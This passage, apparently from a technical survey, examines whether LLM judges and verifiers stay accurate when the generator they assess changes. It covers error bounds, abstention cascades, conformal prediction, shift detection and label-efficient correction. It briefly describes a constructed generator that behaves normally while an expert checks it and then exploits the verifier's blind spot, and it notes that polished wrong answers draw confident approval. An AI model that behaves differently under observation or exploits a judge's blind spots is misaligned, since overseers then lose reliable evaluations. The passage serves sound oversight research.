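This bound allows correct verdicts to change, because $\lambda$ accounts for any such change. The developer can estimate the divergence without labels by comparing verdicts on outputs from both generators.

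But the estimate needs many outputs. Its sampling error depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of examples that its judges can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 outputs from each generator, the published formula adds 57 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence, or 7 points with a million outputs from each. A language model with billions of weights could have a far higher VC dimension. Finding the pair of judges that disagree most is also computationally intractable for most classes.

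Collecting more unlabelled outputs does not help estimate $\lambda$. Suppose the class contains only the lenient and strict judges from the earlier example. The strict judge has the lower combined risk, 8.2% on A plus 12.9% on B, so $\lambda$ is 21.1%. The bound for the lenient judge is then at least 28.4%, even if the divergence is zero. Computing this bound requires the 12.9%, which the developer can't measure without labels from B.

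### Small differences over many tokens

These bounds are loose but usable when there are three kinds of answer. Real outputs are long strings of tokens, and treating "correct answer" as one outcome ignores every difference in wording between correct answers.

Suppose B differs from A by a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats per token (the nat is the unit of KL divergence for natural logarithms). That is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. The divergences of successive tokens add up, so a 500-token response has a total of 5 nats. A standard inequality then limits the distance to

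$$d_{\text{TV}} \leq \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}} = \sqrt{1 - e^{-5}} \approx 0.997,$$

which is almost no limit at all. The actual distance depends on how the differences are spread over the tokens. The table treats every token as a toss of the coin, fair for A and biased for B, with a judge whose risk on A is 7.3%.

| Tokens | Distance | Risk on B by the distance bound | Largest ratio | Risk on B by the ratio bound |
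|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 25% | 3.7 | 27% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 45% | 700 | over 100% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 59% | 490,000 | over 100% |
| 500 | 0.88 | 96% | 3 × 10²⁸ | over 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.998 | over 100% | 6 × 10¹¹³ | over 100% |

At 500 tokens, the averaged bound from Tang and colleagues is vacuous as well, at about 35 times the maximum possible risk.

This doesn't mean the judge gets worse. The coin could stand for a choice between "so" and "therefore", which has no effect on whether a proof is valid. The bounds fail because they use so little information about where the judge errs that they have to allow for its errors falling on the responses with many uses of "therefore". Singh and colleagues measured drops of only 1 to 6 points on new generators, even though the new generators' long solutions could easily be this different from the old ones.

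Measuring the distance is a smaller problem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. Language models are a partial exception, because a developer who can read both models' probabilities can average $\max(0,\, 1 - B(y \mid x)/A(y \mid x))$ over A's responses. A few thousand responses would give a good estimate. This stops working if the judge sees only a final answer and the generator reasons at length beforehand, because the probability of the answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it.

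### What a tighter bound costs

One remedy is to limit how far training moves the generator. Since $d_{\text{TV}} \leq \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, a limit of 0.005 nats per response keeps B within 0.05 of A in total variation distance, which adds at most 5 percentage points to the judge's risk. Over 500 tokens, that allows 0.00001 nats per token, a thousandth of the drift in the table. Such a limit also severely restricts how much the generator can improve, because the same inequality applies to the set of correct answers. B's share of correct answers can be at most 5 points higher than A's.

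Reinforcement learning limits drift with trust regions, but common versions do not control the distance between whole responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a method that ignores tokens whose probabilities have changed too much. This alters the training signal but does not change the distance between the two generators, and the error accumulates over the sequence. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an early change affects all the tokens after it, so using the same limit for every token constrains long responses only loosely. Both papers study whether training improves the generator's expected reward, not judge error, but token-level changes accumulate over long responses in either case.

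A limit on the density ratio is easier to justify when it follows from how the developer made B. If B is best-of-$n$ sampling from A, the chosen response is in the error set only if at least one of the $n$ candidates is, so the risk is at most $n R_A(h)$ for responses of any length. Picking the best of four answers from A gives the same 29% bound as before. Mixtures also have a built-in limit. A judge certified at 2% on a mixture in which B wrote a tenth of the responses has a risk of at most 20% on B alone. No such limit is available for a new model with new weights.

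The most attractive option is to compare generators through the features that the judge uses, such as its internal embeddings or final scores, because the distributions of these features are never further apart than those of the texts and can be far closer. This works only if the judge is equally likely to be wrong about answers with the same feature value from either generator. The simplest feature is the judge's verdict. On A, the judge is wrong about 9.2% of the answers it accepts and 5.2% of those it rejects. It accepts 78.9% of B's answers, so if those rates carried over, its risk on B would be 8.3%. The actual risk is almost twice that, because the answers it accepts from B are more often subtly wrong.

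Learning features that make the generators look alike, as DIAL does, has the same problem. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a case in which the features match and the error on the old data is small, but the classifier still fails on the new data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) traces part of the problem to information that the features discard, which causes an error that can't be observed without labels for the new data.

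### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose A used a style of argument in 0.1% of its answers, B uses it in 20%, and the judge always accepts it. These arguments could all be valid or all be invalid without changing the correct verdict on any other answer.

A sample of 792 labelled answers from A has a 45% chance of containing no example of the new style. If it contains none, the developer sees the same labels, the same outputs from B and the same judge scores in both worlds. But the judge's risk on B is 20 percentage points higher in the second world. Any estimate computed from these data is the same in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 10 points in one of them. An upper bound that holds in both must be at least as high as the risk in the second.

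Further unlabelled outputs would only give a more precise estimate of how often B uses the new style. Confidence scores and second opinions from other models don't settle the question by themselves, because they are also computed from the same text. They help only if the developer has reason to trust them on the new style. More labelled outputs from A would help here, since 10,000 of them would include about ten examples of the style, but no number would be enough if A never used it.

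*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turns this kind of argument into theorems about learning. They apply to any method that gets labelled examples from an old distribution and unlabelled examples from a new one, however many it gets. For any such method, there are cases where the correct labels never change and a single classifier does well on both distributions, yet the method has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time on the new data. A second theorem gives the same result when the divergence between the distributions is small but no classifier in the class does well on both. Although the theorems are about learning, the reasoning also applies to estimating the error of a finished judge, because the estimator has the same data in either world.

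The two assumptions do give a guarantee when both hold, as the bound with $\lambda$ shows, but a developer without new labels can check only the divergence. Reweighting the old examples doesn't solve this problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks that look alike without new labels. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and does the reverse in the other.

Stronger assumptions can rule out the bad world, but some come close to assuming the conclusion. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound that requires the risk to be small wherever the old data are uninformative. Other assumptions still require an impractical amount of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the required number of examples can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small class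 is known to contain the right classifier. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which helps when there are few possible inputs, but the number of possible 500-token responses is enormous.

### Recent theory on verifiers

The bound from Tang and colleagues fits this argument because it assumes that the old data cover the new generator's responses. It also depends on the reward model's error relative to the true reward, which they note usually can't be observed from preference comparisons.

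A result in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) looks more like a counterexample. The paper studies verifiers that check a solution step by step. An ordinary verifier, trained on labelled solutions from one distribution, is not safe to use with a generator that keeps revising a rejected step until something passes. The paper's "trustable" verifiers are safe because, on most problems, they accept no faulty solution, whichever generator wrote it.

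They escape the two-worlds argument because their training data determine the correct verdict even on responses that no generator has written yet. For each training problem, a gold-standard reasoner supplies a small, complete set of correct solutions, and any departure from them counts as faulty. This doesn't suit proofs that can be written in many equally good ways. The method also assumes a finite set of possible steps and a known class that contains a perfect verifier. The guarantee does not cover a change in the problems.

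If problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees only one for each, the number of training problems needed can, in the worst case, grow with the number of verifiers in the class instead of its logarithm. For a class of judges with 80-bit descriptions, this means about 10²⁴ problems instead of about 55, before accounting for other factors. Classes with a convenient structure need far fewer.

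*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total number of mistakes a verifier will ever make, without assuming that solutions come from a fixed distribution. The sequence of solutions can be arbitrary, and the generator may even react to the verifier's verdicts. A developer can also set a separate limit on the more dangerous mistake, accepting a faulty step, but the verifier will then reject more valid ones. The guarantee holds when the generator changes, but it depends on an expert who reveals the first faulty step of each solution after the verifier has judged it. The verifier therefore keeps receiving labels from the new distribution or, in a variant, gets a full set of correct solutions in advance.

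In the same paper, Balcan and colleagues show what can happen without that feedback by constructing a generator that behaves normally as long as an expert checks its steps. A verifier trained on records of those interactions makes one seemingly harmless mistake, rejecting a valid step. The generator then moves to a faulty step that almost never appeared in the records, so the verifier has no basis for rejecting it. With the same amount of data, training on such records rather than on the situations that the verifier's own verdicts create can raise the rate of accepted errors by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the class.

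## Can a judge keep its error rate down by abstaining?

Verifiers need a steady supply of labels to stay reliable as the generator changes. A less demanding precaution is to let the judge give a verdict only when it is confident and pass every other case to a stronger judge or a person. If the judge is less confident about outputs it tends to misjudge, it will abstain more often, rather than err more often, when the generator's outputs become harder to judge.

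This approach, selective judging, needs a confidence score $c(x,y)$ for each verdict and a threshold $t$. The judge answers if the score is at least $t$ and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{answer rate} = P_{D,G}\big(c(x,y) \geq t\big), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P_{D,G}\big(h(x,y) \neq z^*(x,y) \,\big|\, c(x,y) \geq t\big).$$

The answer rate, often called coverage, is the share of cases that get a verdict, and the selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. Like ordinary judge risk, both depend on the generator $G$.

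### Choosing the threshold

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for judges that compare two responses. The method uses human preference as the ground truth, so it controls how often the judge agrees with people. The developer chooses a target, such as 85% agreement, and an acceptable probability of missing it, which Jung and colleagues set to 10%.

The method needs a usable confidence score. The probability that the model gives to its preferred response was far too high to serve as one. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72.4% of the time, and its probabilities differed from its actual agreement by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number was no better.

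Jung and colleagues instead have the model imitate five annotators, one at a time. Each prompt contains five past choices by one annotator, and the model predicts that annotator's choice on the new pair. They average the predicted probabilities for each option across the five annotators and use the higher average as the confidence score. This reduced the gap to 9.5 points. Examples with random labels still reduced it to 11.3 points, so most of the gain did not come from imitating real people.

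The threshold comes from a calibration set, typically 500 pairs with human labels. For each candidate threshold $t$, the developer counts the verdicts at or above it, $m_t$, and how many of them disagree with people, $k_t$. The threshold passes if the binomial upper bound used for held-out tests is no higher than the permitted error rate $\alpha$:

$$\bar e(m_t, k_t, \beta) \leq \alpha.$$

Testing starts with the strictest threshold and moves towards more lenient ones until one fails. The method then uses the last one that passed.

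Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 10%. If the judge makes 12 mistakes on its 200 most confident verdicts, the upper bound on its error rate is 8.8%, so that threshold passes. If it makes 27 mistakes on its 300 most confident verdicts, the observed error rate is 9% but the upper bound is 11.5%, so that threshold fails. Relying on the observed rate alone would be too optimistic. When Jung and colleagues used only the observed rate with single judges on summaries, they met the target in only 47.5% to 79% of runs.

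The method needs no correction for trying many thresholds. It can end up with one that is too lenient only if it accepts the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most $\beta$.

Jung and colleagues then arrange several judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judges every pair. GPT-3.5-turbo gets the pairs on which Mistral-7B is not confident enough, and GPT-4-turbo gets whatever remains. If GPT-4-turbo is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. The method calibrates each judge only on pairs that the earlier judges did not answer, and allows it a third of the total failure probability. The cascade meets the target if every judge meets it on the pairs it answers.

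GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair in ChatArena, a collection of about 5,200 comparisons of chatbot responses to real users. The cascade met an 85% agreement target in 91% of 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data, in line with the theory. It gave verdicts on 63.2% of pairs and needed GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of those verdicts. People also tended to disagree about the pairs on which it abstained.

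*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to another mode of evaluation with its own threshold. This produced more verdicts than abstaining immediately, and the share of wrong verdicts stayed within the target in every configuration.

### A test on unseen models

The theorem in *Trust or Escalate* requires the calibration pairs to be independent draws from the distribution on which the judge will later be used. To see what happens when this condition fails, Jung and colleagues randomly divided ChatArena into two sets with no models in common, calibrated the cascade on one set and tested it on the other. The table shows the results over 1,000 splits.

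| Target agreement | Average agreement | Answer rate | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

More than 90% of runs met each target even though the models had changed. The cascade answered slightly less often, giving verdicts on 55.4% of pairs at the 85% target, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary test.

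This result is encouraging, but it was observed only for the models in ChatArena, and the theorem does not guarantee it for others. The models were divided at random, so there is no reason to expect either set to be newer or stronger, whereas developers usually replace a generator with a better one. Running 1,000 splits makes a lucky result unlikely, but every split draws on the same comparisons and models. At the 85% target, average agreement was only 85.2%, so a slightly harder set of models could have pushed many runs below the target.

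### Confident mistakes

Abstention protects against a new generator only if the judge is unsure about the verdicts that the new generator causes it to get wrong. The judge in the worked example accepts 60 of every 100 subtly wrong answers. Suppose it is confident about 90% of correct answers and 90% of obviously wrong ones, and makes a confident mistake on 1% of each. Suppose also that it is confident about 15 of the 40 subtly wrong answers it rejects. The table shows how the results vary with its confidence about the 60 it accepts.

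| Confident mistakes per 100 subtly wrong answers | Answer rate on A | Selective risk on A | Answer rate on B | Selective risk on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.5% | 1.4% | 76.0% | 2.4% |
| 45 | 88.5% | 3.6% | 84.0% | 11.7% |

In both cases, the judge would meet a 5% error target on A. If it is usually unsure about its subtle mistakes, it answers less often on B and still meets the target. If it is usually confident about them, more than a tenth of its verdicts on B are wrong, but its answer rate falls by only 4.5 points, so the developer has little reason to suspect a problem.

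Real judges make confident mistakes. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list. When the two responses being compared were matched in style, Jev was more confident in a random correct verdict than in a random wrong one 84% of the time. The figure was 76% when the styles were not matched, and guessing would give 50%. On prose with no reference answer, every LLM judge in the test was close to chance but still confident. If style affects confidence this way, a generator may get confident approval for polished wrong answers.

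A cascade does not catch a judge's confident mistakes, because it passes on only the cases the judge is unsure about. Asking other judges about the confident cases anyway may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the median verdict of three LLM judges, and the median gave the same wrong answer on 82. For a similar model called Decider, the median did so on 73 of 84. Some of the labels may be wrong, since so many models disagreed with them.

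*Calibrated Decision Rewards* provides some evidence in the other direction, since a judge's probabilities remained accurate on a small model it had never seen. A more direct test would compare how confident a judge is in its mistakes on an older generator and on a newer, stronger one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction represents uncertainty by giving a set of possible verdicts instead of one. The set contains the correct verdict with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", a set containing both amounts to abstaining.

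In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this to judges that rate texts from 1 to 5. In the simplest version, the developer measures how far the judge's ratings are from human ratings on a calibration set. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If the margin is 1.2 points, a new rating of 3.5 becomes an interval from 2.3 to 4.7. The error on the new text is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it falls within the margin at least 90% of the time.

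This argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but generally fails when the calibration examples come from an old generator and the new example comes from a different one. Even without a shift, the intervals may be too wide to be useful. When GPT-4o mini rated solutions to school mathematics problems, one method's intervals contained the human rating 95.7% of the time, but averaged 3.53 points wide on a scale spanning four points.

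Weighted conformal prediction extends the method to covariate shift by weighting each calibration example by its density ratio. The guarantee is exact if the developer knows the ratios, but the ratios become extreme for long responses from different language models.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, avoid such extreme ratios by assuming that the judge's inputs come from a few fixed groups and that only the groups' shares change. All members of a group then have the same ratio. If one generator's share of the responses rises from 20% to 60%, its calibration examples count three times as much. The developer estimates the shares by counting unlabelled examples, which leaves a range of plausible values for each. CS-WCP includes a verdict in the set if any combination of values within those ranges would include it. The guarantee is

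$$P(\text{the set contains the correct verdict}) \geq 1 - \alpha - \delta - \tau - \kappa,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate and $\delta$ is the probability that the ranges exclude the true shares. The other two terms measure departures from the assumption: $\tau$ covers changes within groups, and $\kappa$ covers changes in the correct verdict for a given input. Unlabelled data cannot put an upper limit on either. Shihab and Afrin also prove that if correct verdicts could change freely, any method with a 90% guarantee would need sets with an average of at least 1.8 verdicts. A judge with two possible verdicts would then have to abstain at least 80% of the time.

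Eight small judges were tested on 336 artificial shifts with a 90% target. Of these, 288 changed only the proportions of answers from the same three generators.

| Method | Sets containing the correct verdict | Shifts where this fell below 90% | Sets with a single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 95.4% | 44 | 34.2% |
| Weighted, with known shares | 96.4% | 27 | 29.4% |
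| CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 25.6% |

CS-WCP abstained on about 74% of cases by returning both verdicts. Such a set cannot be wrong, so all the misses came from the other 26%, where about one in ten single verdicts was wrong. Ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter setting did almost as well with about as many abstentions, and its coverage fell below 90% in 16 shifts.

Shihab and Afrin also tested 336 shifts between real tasks, where the groups were only approximate. CS-WCP's sets contained the correct verdict 96.2% of the time, compared with 88.2% for ordinary conformal prediction. But at most 13% of CS-WCP's sets had a single verdict.

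CS-WCP suits a service that changes how it divides requests among known models, but it offers little help with a new model. None of the calibration data comes from the new model, so its density ratio has no upper limit, and CS-WCP would return both verdicts every time.

### Promising a minimum answer rate

A judge can meet almost any error target by abstaining on nearly everything. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies when a system can guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum answer rate after covariate shift. The developer has labelled old data, unlabelled new data and a known upper bound on the density ratio between them. The procedure either certifies both guarantees or refuses to certify.

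If the developer knows nothing else about the ratios, then in some cases no valid procedure can reliably certify both promises, however much data it has, even though both are achievable with a margin. Certification becomes possible if the developer knows the ratios or can estimate them for groups fixed in advance. Halving the gap between the promised answer rate and the highest achievable one takes about four times as many labels.

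In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 when it was given the ratios, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of its certificates was wrong. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but its error rate was significantly higher than certified in 662 of them.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test on real data, with question answering instead of judging. The calibration questions came from SQuAD and the new ones from NewsQA, a dataset about news articles. The system had to answer at least 60% of the new questions, with no more than 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure refused to issue a certificate in all 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Based on labels for the new questions, the refusals appear to have been correct, because at a 10% error rate Llama could have answered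 only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. The simpler method almost always issued a certificate for Llama, whose answers were then wrong 27.8% of the time. More data would not help in a case like this, so the developer has to improve the model or promise less.

### Detecting a shift and setting a new threshold

Developers usually know when they replace a generator, but a supplier can update a model without notice, and users' requests can change at any time. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines abstention with automatic detection of changes. The paper tests models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a news story or possible purposes of a bank customer's message. The tests covered new tasks, changes in how often each option was correct, and altered lists of options, but not a change in a judged generator.

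SHIFT-JEV chooses its thresholds with the same kind of sequential test as *Trust or Escalate*. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of data it has calibration labels for. With a 10% error target, Qwen3-0.6B answered 51% of familiar inputs and 33% of shifted ones, while Qwen3-4B answered 93% and 60%. Their average error rates on the shifted inputs were 5.2% and 6.2%, but the rate exceeded 10% in 4 of 27 tests for Qwen3-0.6B and 6 of 27 for Qwen3-4B. With a 5% target, both models abstained on almost all shifted inputs.

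On two datasets with long lists of options, the smaller model was wrong in 30% to 60% of the decisions in its most confident 5%.

Saeed and colleagues tested detection on simulated streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 that were partly or wholly shifted. One detector measured each input's distance from familiar ones in the model's internal representation of the text, and raised an alarm when enough excess distance had built up. When all the later inputs came from a new task, it detected the shift in 97% to 98% of streams, after about 12 inputs. When the inputs looked familiar and only the frequencies of the correct options had changed, this detector and those based on confidence almost never detected the shift. Counting how often the model chose each option detected that kind of shift in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 inputs, but also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged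 streams.

For a judge, the equivalent is its acceptance rate. In the worked example, the acceptance rate rises from 52.3% on A to 78.9% on B, and such a test would probably detect the change quickly. But the rate would also rise if B were a better generator, so an alarm can prompt a developer to collect labels but can't show whether the judge has become less accurate.

After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold. The switch reduced errors in most cases, but it worked less well on high-confidence mistakes. On MMLU exam questions, the share of streams with an error rate above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

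Once labels for the new task arrive, the method retrains the model and certifies a new threshold on 160 labelled examples. On a dataset of user requests, the smaller model then answered 44.5% of inputs with a 4.5% error rate, and the larger one answered 67% with a 3.5% error rate. On messages from bank customers, both models abstained on every input. On financial tweets, the smaller model answered 1.2% of inputs and got 40% of those wrong, while the larger one answered 7.3% and got 27% wrong, but these error rates are based on only about 5 and 22 answers. Saeed and colleagues describe certification on 160 examples as fragile.

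### Adjusting after every response

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, study online risk control, which has a guarantee that holds however the data change. Each response has a risk between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. Before each response, the system predicts an upper limit on this risk, and it abstains or asks for a review if the limit is above a cut-off such as 0.5. It then learns the true risk and adjusts. If $\alpha$ is the permitted share of responses whose risk exceeds the limit, the working level $\alpha_t$ changes by

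$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true risk exceeded the limit and 0 if it did not. Each miss makes the next limit more cautious, and each success relaxes it slightly. After $T$ responses, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha,\, 1-\alpha\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, the bound is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 responses and about 0.5 after 10,000. It holds for every sequence, even if the generator changes repeatedly. But it applies only to the long-run average, so many misses can occur together just after a change.

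Opoku and Banahene tested several such methods on synthetic data and on outputs from small models, arranging the prompts so that their type changed over time. The limit was meant to hold 90% of the time. Limits calibrated once at the start held 33.4% of the time on the synthetic data and 86.7% on the toxicity of GPT-2's text. Methods that kept adjusting reached the target or came within 2 percentage points of it. One of these, PromptShift-CRC, also gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, but the weighting made little difference, and an existing method, DtACI, did as well or better in most settings. On MMLU, every method would have intervened on at least 99.9% of questions, although the model answered 60.5% of them correctly.

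The guarantee requires knowing the true risk of every response, including those the system let through. In scalable oversight, people cannot provide this for every response. A developer could adjust the limit using a random sample of labelled responses, but $T$ would then count only the labelled ones. If people labelled one response in a hundred, the 4.6-point bound would apply only after 100,000 responses.

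## How many new human labels does a changed generator require?

Thresholds and abstention help a developer decide whether to trust a single verdict. After the generator changes, the developer often just wants to know what share of the new generator's answers are correct. A judge can check thousands of answers cheaply, and a few hundred human labels can correct the bias in its verdicts. The labels cost the most, so the developer needs to know whether those for the old generator's answers can be reused and, if not, how many new ones to collect.

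### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Let $\theta$ be the share of correct answers. A judge accepts most correct answers and some incorrect ones, so its acceptance rate is

$$p = \theta\,\text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR}).$$

In the worked example, the judge has a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 90.4% on A. With those rates, its acceptance rate overstates $\theta$ when fewer than about 66% of answers are correct, and understates it when more are. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the standard correction:

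$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula, which comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The judge accepts 52.3% of A's answers, and the formula corrects this to the true figure of 50%.

The developer has to estimate the two rates from labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. With $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect labelled answers, and $n$ judge verdicts, the variance of the estimate is approximately

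$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right].$$

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term in the brackets. A weak judge also magnifies every error. If both rates are 70%, the formula divides by 0.4, so a 1-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 2.5-point error in the estimate.

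Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the responses of two anonymous models. GPT-4.1 mini judged comparisons involving six older chatbots, and the researchers estimated the judge's rates from human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six chatbots, and the correction removed most of the bias. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The labelled and unlabelled comparisons for each chatbot came from a random split of the same data, so this experiment did not test a change of generator.

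### More correct answers or harder mistakes

A new generator usually gets a different share of answers right. Lee and colleagues compared how five estimators cope with that change, assuming that the judge's true positive and true negative rates stay the same:

- the raw acceptance rate on the new answers;
- the share of correct answers in the old labelled data;
- the difference estimator, which adds the average gap between labels and verdicts in the old data to the new acceptance rate (the approach behind prediction-powered inference);
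- the conditional estimator, which assumes that accepted answers are correct as often as before, and likewise for rejected ones;
- the rate-based correction.

Only the rate-based correction stays unbiased. The other estimates, except the raw acceptance rate, depend on the share of old answers that were correct. In a simulation where half of the new answers and between 25% and 75% of the old answers were correct, the rate-based correction had no visible bias.

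The table applies the five estimators to the worked example to show what happens when the assumption fails. It assumes unlimited labels from A and unlimited verdicts on B. In both columns of estimates, 70% of B's answers are correct. The first column assumes the judge's rates are the same on B as on A, and the second uses B's actual mix of mistakes.

| Estimator | Estimate if the judge's rates stay the same | Estimate with B's actual mistakes |
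|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rate | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Old share of correct answers | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Difference | 67.1% | 76.6% |
| Conditional | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Rate-based correction | 70.0% | 81.1% |

With B's actual mistakes, the correction makes the estimate worse. The judge accepts 78.9% of B's answers, 8.9 points above the true 70%, and the formula raises this to 81.1% because it still uses the judge's old rejection rate for wrong answers, 90.4%. The judge now rejects only 58.7% of them, and with that figure the formula would return exactly 70%. The conditional estimator comes closest, but only because two errors partly cancel. A's lower share of correct answers pulls the estimate down, while B's subtle mistakes push it up.

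The developer would get no warning from a confidence interval. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers from A and a very large number of verdicts on B, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 77% to 87%. More labels from A would narrow the interval but not move it closer to 70%.

Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions on both datasets. But the true negative rate also depends on the generator's mistakes, which may differ between the datasets. They acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could break the assumption, and suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses. This would help if the judge's rates within each group stayed the same across the two datasets. In the worked example, the groups would have to be obvious and subtle mistakes,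 and sorting answers that way requires checking them.

### Testing whether the old calibration still holds

Landesberg and Narayan propose using a small number of new labels to check the old ones. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE), works with numerical scores:

1. Using labelled responses from the old generator, learn a function $f$ that converts a judge's score $S$ into an estimate of true quality. A higher score never gives a lower estimate, and $f$ can also allow for features $X$ such as length, since judges often favour long responses.
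2. Have the judge score fresh responses from the new generator, and average the converted scores.
3. Label a sample of the new responses and test whether the true quality $Y$ differs from $f(S,X)$ on average.

The third step is the transport test. It measures the bias of the estimate directly, because

$$\mathbb{E}_B[Y] - \mathbb{E}_B[f(S,X)] = \mathbb{E}_B[Y - f(S,X)].$$

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each new generator. If the average difference is consistent with zero, the developer keeps $f$. Otherwise the developer relearns $f$ from the new generator's labels or declines to report a quality level, although a ranking of generators may still be sound.

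The main experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and learned $f$ on responses by Llama 3.3 70B. Four other generators then answered the same prompts: the same model with a different random seed, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the original model with a new system prompt, and a generator instructed to confuse and mislead the user. The first three passed the test. The misleading generator failed because the converted scores overstated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

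Calibration mattered even for the generators that passed. The 95% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true quality, while intervals based on CJE did so about 95% of the time. But the ground truth in this experiment was GPT-5's score for each response, and the judge was GPT-4.1 nano with the same instructions. The result therefore shows that a cheap judge's scores can predict an expensive judge's after a modest change of generator, but it can't reveal errors that the two judges share.

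A second experiment used programming problems, where the ground truth is more objective because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Landesberg and Narayan learned $f$ on programs by GPT-4o, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Two differently prompted versions of GPT-4o passed the transport test, but their programs worked at almost the same rate as the original's (about 87%), so this was a small change. GPT-4o mini failed the test when it judged its own programs, and the estimates were 6.5 points too high. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to self-preference. But GPT-4o mini was also a weaker programmer than GPT-4o, and the experiment had no outside judge to separate the two explanations.

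CJE is more precise than the rate-based correction but can be far less accurate when the share of good answers changes. On 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses, both gave reliable 95% intervals, but CJE's were about nine times narrower (a margin of 1.5 points instead of 13.6), partly because the rate-based correction discards information by turning each score into a yes or no. Landesberg and Narayan then changed the calibration data so that the first response won 30% or 70% of the time, compared with 51% in the test data. CJE's estimates were off by 14 points, and the rate-based correction's by less than 1 point. CJE is therefore the riskier choice when the new generator's share of good answers is very different from the share in the calibration data and nobody has run the transport test.

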